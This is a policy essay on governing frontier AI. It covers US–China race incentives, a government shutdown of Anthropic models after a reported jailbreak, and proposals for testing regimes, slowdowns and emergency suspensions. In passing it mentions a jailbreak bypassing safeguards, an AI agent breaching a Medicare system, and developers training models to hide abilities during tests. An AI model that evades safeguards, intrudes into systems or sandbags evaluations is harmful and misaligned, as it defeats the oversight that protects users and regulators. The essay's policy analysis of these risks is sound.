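- People gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control.

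These dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one is little reason to dismiss the others. Of these, bargaining theory best explains preventive war. Officials can count a rival's missiles but can't reliably measure what its AI can do, so both sides may expect to win a confrontation. The country that is behind also faces the same commitment problem as a developer that expects a crisis to strengthen the government. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would push states to automate more nuclear decisions, leaving leaders less time in a crisis.

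The most important reply concerns the fourth assumption, because one country's choice can affect the other's. Let r₁ be the chance that the rival races if a country races, and r₀ the chance that it races if the country holds back. With the payoffs above, racing is worth 4 − 2r₁ on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3r₀. Holding back is therefore better if

2r₁ − 3r₀ > 1.

If r₁ is 0.9 and r₀ is 0.2, holding back has a payoff of 2.4, compared with 2.2 for racing. But if r₀ is 0.5, racing has the higher payoff, 2.2 compared with 1.5. On these payoffs, holding back is better only if it has a large effect on what the rival does.

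The danger of a race makes restraint easier to justify. Suppose it lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2 and of racing together from 2 to 1. With r₁ at 0.9 and r₀ at 0.5, holding back now has a higher expected value than racing, 1.5 compared with 1.1. However, a rival that races alone may also endanger the country that waits. If that lowers the worst outcome from 0 to −1, the expected value of holding back falls to 1, and racing is again slightly better. The case against racing is thus strongest if restraint influences the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they think this certainty is implausible.

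### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. (Two of the three also wrote the 2025 paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.) Public evidence of intent to race is clearer on the American side. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

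Xi Jinping's talk of cooperation is weak evidence that China isn't racing to AGI, because a government racing in secret would have reason to talk the same way. Chinese companies' chip purchases are better evidence. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip they can buy under US licences, yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has noted a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country trying to reach AGI as fast as possible would probably buy every good chip it could. Bessent attributes the lack of orders to China's desire to build its own chips, which suggests that it is preparing for a long competition rather than one decisive finish.

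China's armed forces may be in more of a hurry. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that they want AI to speed up decisions so that they can act faster than their opponents. They can do that with models well short of AGI.

### How large the gap is

Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. He has a political interest in saying that US controls work, but few analysts doubt that China is behind. The gap in models is much smaller. Amodei estimates it at six to 12 months, and open-weight models, the strongest of which are mostly Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones. These figures are compatible because Amodei was describing how large the lead can get.

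Chinese developers have kept the gap small partly by training efficiently and partly by renting American chips in other countries. They may also have trained on the answers of American models. The November rule on foreign data centres is meant to stop the renting, so the gap could widen in 2027. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that US authorities are also investigating possible chip smuggling by a businesswoman tied to Megaspeed International.

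A four-month gap limits what an order against an American developer can achieve. Commerce could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. No order can recall a similar Chinese model once its developer has published the weights, so restricting the American one only helps until then. Four months may be enough for defenders to fix the flaws a model can find, as Anthropic hoped when it restricted Mythos Preview, but only if they have access to the model during that time.

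Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But that lead helps only those whom Washington allows to use American models. After the June order, approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while hospitals and banks in allied countries faced the same attackers without it.

### How Beijing deals with its developers

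Chinese developers need a form of official approval that American ones do not, although American opponents of regulation often suggest that China lets its developers move as fast as they like. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must assess the security of a generative AI service with influence on public opinion, and register it with the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. Authorities announced two newly registered services in Beijing in July 2026 and two in Shanghai in September, according to headlines on the business news site Yicai listed beside 第一财经's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

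This review mostly covers what a service may say, including about politics, so it doesn't prove that China tests more thoroughly for hacking or weapons abilities. But it gives officials a formal chance to stop a launch, whereas the US government has relied on voluntary tests and, in June, an export-control letter.

Beijing also guards its companies' staff and technology. In 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and held their passports. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that started in China and moved to Singapore. American officials had similar aims when they barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5.

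Both governments also try to influence which chips developers use. Washington decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, while Beijing has discouraged companies from buying them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. Beijing still depended on the company's engineers to find out whether Huawei's chips would work.

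The largest difference is that a Chinese developer that objected could not expect an independent court to overrule the national leadership. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators less than two weeks earlier. Anthropic also faced retaliation for public criticism, according to Judge Lin, but it won an injunction within weeks and later listed its shares.

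This difference also affects the evidence. Anthropic's lawsuits put officials' emails and draft contracts on the public record. Chinese companies negotiate in private, so outsiders see the government's orders and the companies' compliance but little of the bargaining. They may therefore overestimate how much Beijing gets its way.

Beijing also encourages developers to publish their weights, and at a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi urged other countries to use open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This wins foreign users, but Beijing has given up the power, which Washington kept, to switch off a model that turns out to be dangerous.

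### Countries that depend on foreign models

The June order treated allies and adversaries alike. A foreign bank or ministry that wants a model like Mythos 5 now has to persuade the developer and, in practice, the US government.

Governments in this position have few powers to use in a crisis. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU, but it cannot make a developer supply a model that Washington has ordered switched off. Australia can fine OpenAI or refuse permits for its data centres, yet after the Medicare breach its intelligence agency had to ask the company what the agent had done. In the bargaining model, such a government has a low p, because it is unlikely to get what it wants by force, and a high c_G, because it will lose a service it relies on if the developer leaves.

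Europeans and Indians were arguing for their own technology well before June. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to his Microsoft email after US sanctions. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. Two months later, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service in about a week.

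In both cases, a foreign government's decision interfered with a service that a local institution used every day. The Fable 5 order is a stronger example for people who want European or Indian models, because the customers had done nothing to attract sanctions. Europe has Mistral, a French developer, and in April 2025 India's government chose Sarvam AI to build a national model.

A national model would protect basic services from a foreign shutdown and might handle local languages better. It would also improve a government's outside option when it bargains with an American developer. But a government that needs the strongest available model, for example to find flaws in its networks before an attacker does, would gain little from one that is a year behind.

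A country that trains its own model will probably still need American chips. The November rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This makes it easier for those countries to rent computing power from an American company than to build their own, so a rule aimed at China may make them more dependent on the United States.

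Chinese open-weight models offer a cheaper alternative. A government can run one on its own machines, and nobody can withdraw it. The government still relies on the Chinese developer for the next version and has to check the model for hidden faults. China is promoting this option. Asia Times (2026) reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference. Xi later proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

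The United States has responded with agreements of its own, including one with nine countries on AI supply chains. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI. This competition gives third countries some bargaining power. If Washington often cuts off friendly countries, more of them will accept the Chinese offer, and American developers can use that prospect to argue for narrower orders.

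### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have begun to talk about the risks. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue between officials in September, held in the United States as part of the trade talks. On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ slightly. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

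It is not clear that this exchange took place, so it is best treated as scheduled. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that meeting does not seem to have counted as the exchange. Five days later, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next round as due that month.

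On 10 November, Bessent had set out an ambitious agenda in which he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri similarly proposes that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Even modest progress would affect bargaining at home. If American officials knew that Chinese developers had to pass comparable tests, American developers would find it harder to argue that testing would give China the lead.

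Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not take major military actions without human involvement. VOA reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Bessent's wording resembles Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, but it could allow weapons that Anthropic meant to exclude, such as a drone that chooses its own targets during an operation ordered by a general.

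Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, negotiators can exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or chips, but a trade dispute could also stop the dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced the new chip rule, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but he told the other leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

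The incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network during a test, for example, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The warning would have to arrive before Beijing decided how to respond. But governments can pass on only what they know, and developers have sometimes taken weeks to find and report an incident. Unless developers do both much faster, Chinese officials may detect the next intrusion before Washington can explain it.

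## Agreements that could hold in the next crisis

The US and Chinese governments have announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials and developers have no similar published procedure for the next emergency between them, although they have made several partial agreements and proposed many more. These agreements can help by giving both sides the same facts, making promises harder to break, or assuring a developer that its rivals will wait too. None of them does all three, and each leaves at least one party free to back out.

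### The June executive order

On 2 June, ten days before Commerce restricted Fable 5, Trump signed an order on early government access to powerful models. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. The government tests models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
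2. A developer can ask whether its unreleased model counts.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The two sides choose those partners together.

The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

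Early access lets officials object before customers depend on a model, when a delay does less damage than a recall. But The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* notes that developers can decline to take part without penalty. The government also gave up almost nothing, because agencies keep their existing powers and nobody can enforce the order's terms in court. Commerce could therefore turn to export controls ten days later without violating the order.

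*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but points out that it creates a substantial review system. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 supports that description.

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the detailed framework. They finished on time, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen it before a White House briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published it.

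Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason does not apply to deadlines or to who makes the decision. Developers had hoped the framework would make reviews more consistent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. If the procedure stays secret, outsiders cannot tell when either side has broken it, so breaking it does little harm to either side's reputation.

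### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos models to selected defenders. It published four proposed criteria when it brought back Fable 5. The last column below is a rough attempt to apply them to Amazon's finding.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding in June |
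|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the technique works for | Apparently low, but officials feared otherwise |
| Ease of weaponization | How little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack | Unclear from public evidence |
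| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain the technique | Unclear; Amazon had it within two days of the launch |

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

A shared scale would put more pressure on both sides to explain their reasoning when one calls a flaw minor and the other calls it a national security threat. But the draft leaves open who assigns the scores and what score would justify government action, so a developer could score its own flaws too low, and an official could treat any flaw in a Mythos-class model as severe.

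Security specialists have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a comparable scale for ordinary software flaws, since 2005. It helps companies sort large numbers of reports, though trained people still disagree about individual scores. That suggests the jailbreak scale will work better for sorting routine findings than for settling a dispute over one model.

### Evaluators inside the company

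Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what the company calls "employee-like access" to its models. An evaluator who works inside a developer can check claims that officials would otherwise have to take on trust. If evaluators can also read test logs, they may find an incident like the Medicare breach before the developer does.

The developer can still limit what the evaluator sees or publishes, as OpenAI did when it restricted outside analysis of the Hugging Face attack to one week. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to stay also has a reason to soften its criticism. Officials may learn nothing from the evaluator's presence unless it must report serious incidents to the government.

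Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, and even those are not always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them fast enough.

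### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

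The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control:

- monitoring its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and making sure they do not hack into systems unintentionally,
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and
- an independent board committee that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

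Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it directly. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company can choose a lenient auditor. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law.

The board committee helps by making it harder for managers to ignore their own safety staff. But the reports go to the board, so the accord does little for officials who need to know quickly what a model has done. Its reported terms also don't require the government to give notice, share evidence or give reasons before restricting a model.

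The accord may have some indirect legal force. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices, and it could try the same argument against a company that claimed to follow the accord but did not. Anthropic, now a listed company, also risks lawsuits from investors if it misdescribes its controls. The accord's first deadlines have not yet passed, so there is little evidence about compliance.

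### What Clayton's group has done

Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton. Its members include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026), as well as Vice President JD Vance and Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). A promise from such a group could bind more of the government than a letter from Commerce did, if Trump backed it.

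The group has made little work public so far, and its report is due around 1 February 2027. The clearest follow-up came from the Justice Department, which set up a task force on 5 November to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters. The task force may help protect developers from theft, but it does not help settle their disputes with the government.

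Clayton says existing laws on consumer protection and product liability can deal with harm from AI. He has also compared AI with aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But aviation regulators have a stronger power than he has endorsed for AI, because the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it.

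### A legal power to block releases

Amodei wants Congress to create a comparable power for AI. In his November essay, he proposed compulsory testing by the government or licensed auditors, and a regulator that could ban a model that proves too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Companies would also assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Bessent has suggested an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices US brokers under government supervision. This regulator would give companies a large say in safety reviews. Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, has a similar plan.

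A statute could ease the commitment problem that the June settlement left open. To do so, it would need several parts:

- a published standard for what makes a model too dangerous, even if the test questions stay classified,
- a deadline after which the developer may release the model if the regulator has not objected,
- written reasons for any ban,
- a fast appeal to judges who can see classified evidence, and
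- a rule that agencies cannot use other powers to get around the process.

The last part matters most, because the right to appeal would be worth little if Commerce could lose an appeal and then send an export-control letter. Developers could also break the agreement, for example by training a model to hide an ability during tests or releasing it first in another country.

The EU's AI Act includes a right of appeal, but its main enforcement powers are too new to show how such a system would work in an emergency. In the United States, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority if Democrats won a majority, which they since have. But Trump could veto a bill, and he has resisted tighter rules all year.

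### Proposals to slow down together

A release law would still let developers race to train the next model. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, and Musk supported the idea.

In November, Amodei asked Congress to impose the limits. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a regulator extends the period, before using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. This would slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Beyond that, a law could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or stop them from training and deploying models above a certain level until they have matching safeguards. He prefers the second approach because it rewards companies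 for developing safeguards sooner.

Altman and Brockman replied within hours. They proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, under which a company would have to prove its safeguards before moving up a level. They did not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

OpenAI also suggested comparing companies' progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. If a model gives the correct next words a typical probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model might score 6. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate it differently, so a 6 at one company may not be better than a 7 at another. Perplexity also doesn't measure the abilities that companies add after pretraining. It could help an evaluator follow one developer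 over time, but it is a poor basis for an agreement among rivals unless they all run the same test.

Other companies have more to lose from a slowdown. Nvidia's Huang opposes one, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models. Google kept releasing models through the autumn, and one of its managers said in September that the company saw early signs of AI improving itself, Freedom Bunker reports.

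The administration has mostly been hostile to a slowdown. Trump argues that it could help Chinese firms, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). David Sacks, by contrast, backed the idea of slowing down but told AI executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

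### The antitrust problem

Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, but a joint slowdown by competitors could count as a cartel, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The article also reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, US courts usually rule against agreements between competitors to restrict output, and a good motive is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

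Developers could safely lobby Congress together for a slowdown, and they can usually agree on methods for testing models. Agreeing on launch dates, training schedules or limits on computing power is legally risky, and they would need one of three kinds of legal protection to do it.

| Legal cover | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A law that requires each developer to wait | Each company obeys the law, so they need no private agreement | Congress has to pass it |
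| A government-sponsored agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Companies that follow the approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims | Officials must sponsor it, and nobody has shown that it can cover a slowdown |
| A Justice Department business review letter | The department says whether it currently intends to sue | Customers and state governments can still sue |

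The government used section 708 during COVID-19 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A slowdown would be a more unusual use, because it would hold back production to protect national defence. A new exemption written for AI would be safer. It could limit the agreement to particular safety measures, require officials to attend the meetings and expire after a year or two. But it would not protect the companies from European competition law.

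### Replaying 12 June

Suppose Anthropic and the government had agreed on three things before Fable 5 came out. They would use the four severity criteria. The government's contact would be one official who could speak for every agency involved, and Anthropic's would be one executive who could restrict the model at any hour. After a serious report, Anthropic would accept a limited suspension of up to 72 hours, during which Fable 5 would pass every cybersecurity request it detected to the weaker Opus 4.8.

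| Time | What happened | What the procedure would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive told the White House, then Bessent | Both contacts receive the same report |
| Friday, about 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, by its account | The limited suspension begins |
| Friday evening | Commerce restricted both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone | Most users keep Fable 5, and vetted defenders keep Mythos 5 |
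| The weekend | Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington | Both sides test the technique on Fable 5 and weaker models, then score it |
| Monday 15 June | Talks ended without relief | The suspension ends at 1 p.m. unless the two sides extend it |

A limited suspension is easier to accept because the two sides need not agree on the facts first. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that the bypass is dangerous, while Anthropic thinks it is 1%. If it is dangerous, it will cause harm worth 100 over the three days. A full shutdown prevents all the harm but costs 10. A limited suspension prevents 90% of it and costs 0.5. (The figures are invented.)

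Officials then value the shutdown at 20 − 10 = 10 and the limited suspension at 18 − 0.5 = 17.5. Anthropic values them at −9 and 0.4. Both sides prefer the limited suspension, even though they still disagree about the danger. This assumes officials care about the losses to Anthropic and its users. If they care only about security, they will still prefer the full shutdown, by 20 to 18.

The procedure would probably have prevented both the dispute over whether anyone could reach Amodei and the order based on nationality. By Monday the testers could also have checked Anthropic's claim that weaker models could produce the same exploit.

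They would still have disagreed about where the bypass might lead. The criterion for capability gain covers what a jailbreak has already let someone do, whereas officials feared what a more skilled user might get out of Fable 5 later. Testers could try the technique on harder tasks, but three days of failed attempts would not prove that no attacker could succeed. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and no score would have met that demand. The scale also does not account for their suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access.

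The rule for what happened after 72 hours would therefore have affected which side was under pressure. If the suspension ended automatically, officials would have had to produce evidence or persuade Anthropic to extend it. Anthropic would have been under pressure if the suspension continued until both sides agreed to end it. But even an indefinite block on cybersecurity requests would have harmed Anthropic's users much less than the shutdown did.

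### Who writes the rules, and who runs the tests

Some critics think formal rules would mainly protect the companies that already lead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that large developers can afford the lawyers to shape the rules and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei talks a lot about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The leak in October of a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress gave critics another argument.

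The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, and that business loses influence once an issue becomes politically prominent. That makes capture less likely now, though not in five years if the public loses interest. Amodei would apply the rules only to developers at or near the frontier, but he has not said where the line would fall, so start-ups and open-weight developers cannot yet judge the burden on them.

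Sacks' main complaint is delay. He calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicts that models will wait in line while China moves ahead (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). He would be right about the queue if models arrived faster than testers could handle them. If five developers each submit a model every seven weeks, the testers receive about 37 a year. With each test taking 30 days, they need to test about three models at once to keep up. If they can test only two at once, they finish about 24 a year and the backlog grows by 13.

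CAISI, with its small budget, could easily end up in that position. Congress could charge developers for the testing. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster over the following decade. But a regulator that depends on such fees may become too eager to please the companies that pay them.

The government may also prefer to keep its discretion, since developers who are unsure exactly what is allowed may be more cautious. Commerce kept the right to reimpose its June restrictions if circumstances changed, and officials who expect surprises will want to keep such powers. But this discretion also discourages developers from sharing unreleased models or reporting flaws early.

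An emergency exception could address part of this concern if officials could not use it whenever the normal process was inconvenient. In American federal courts, for example, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents to an extension. Officials with a similar power over AI could stop a model within hours and would then have two weeks to show a court why it should stay off.
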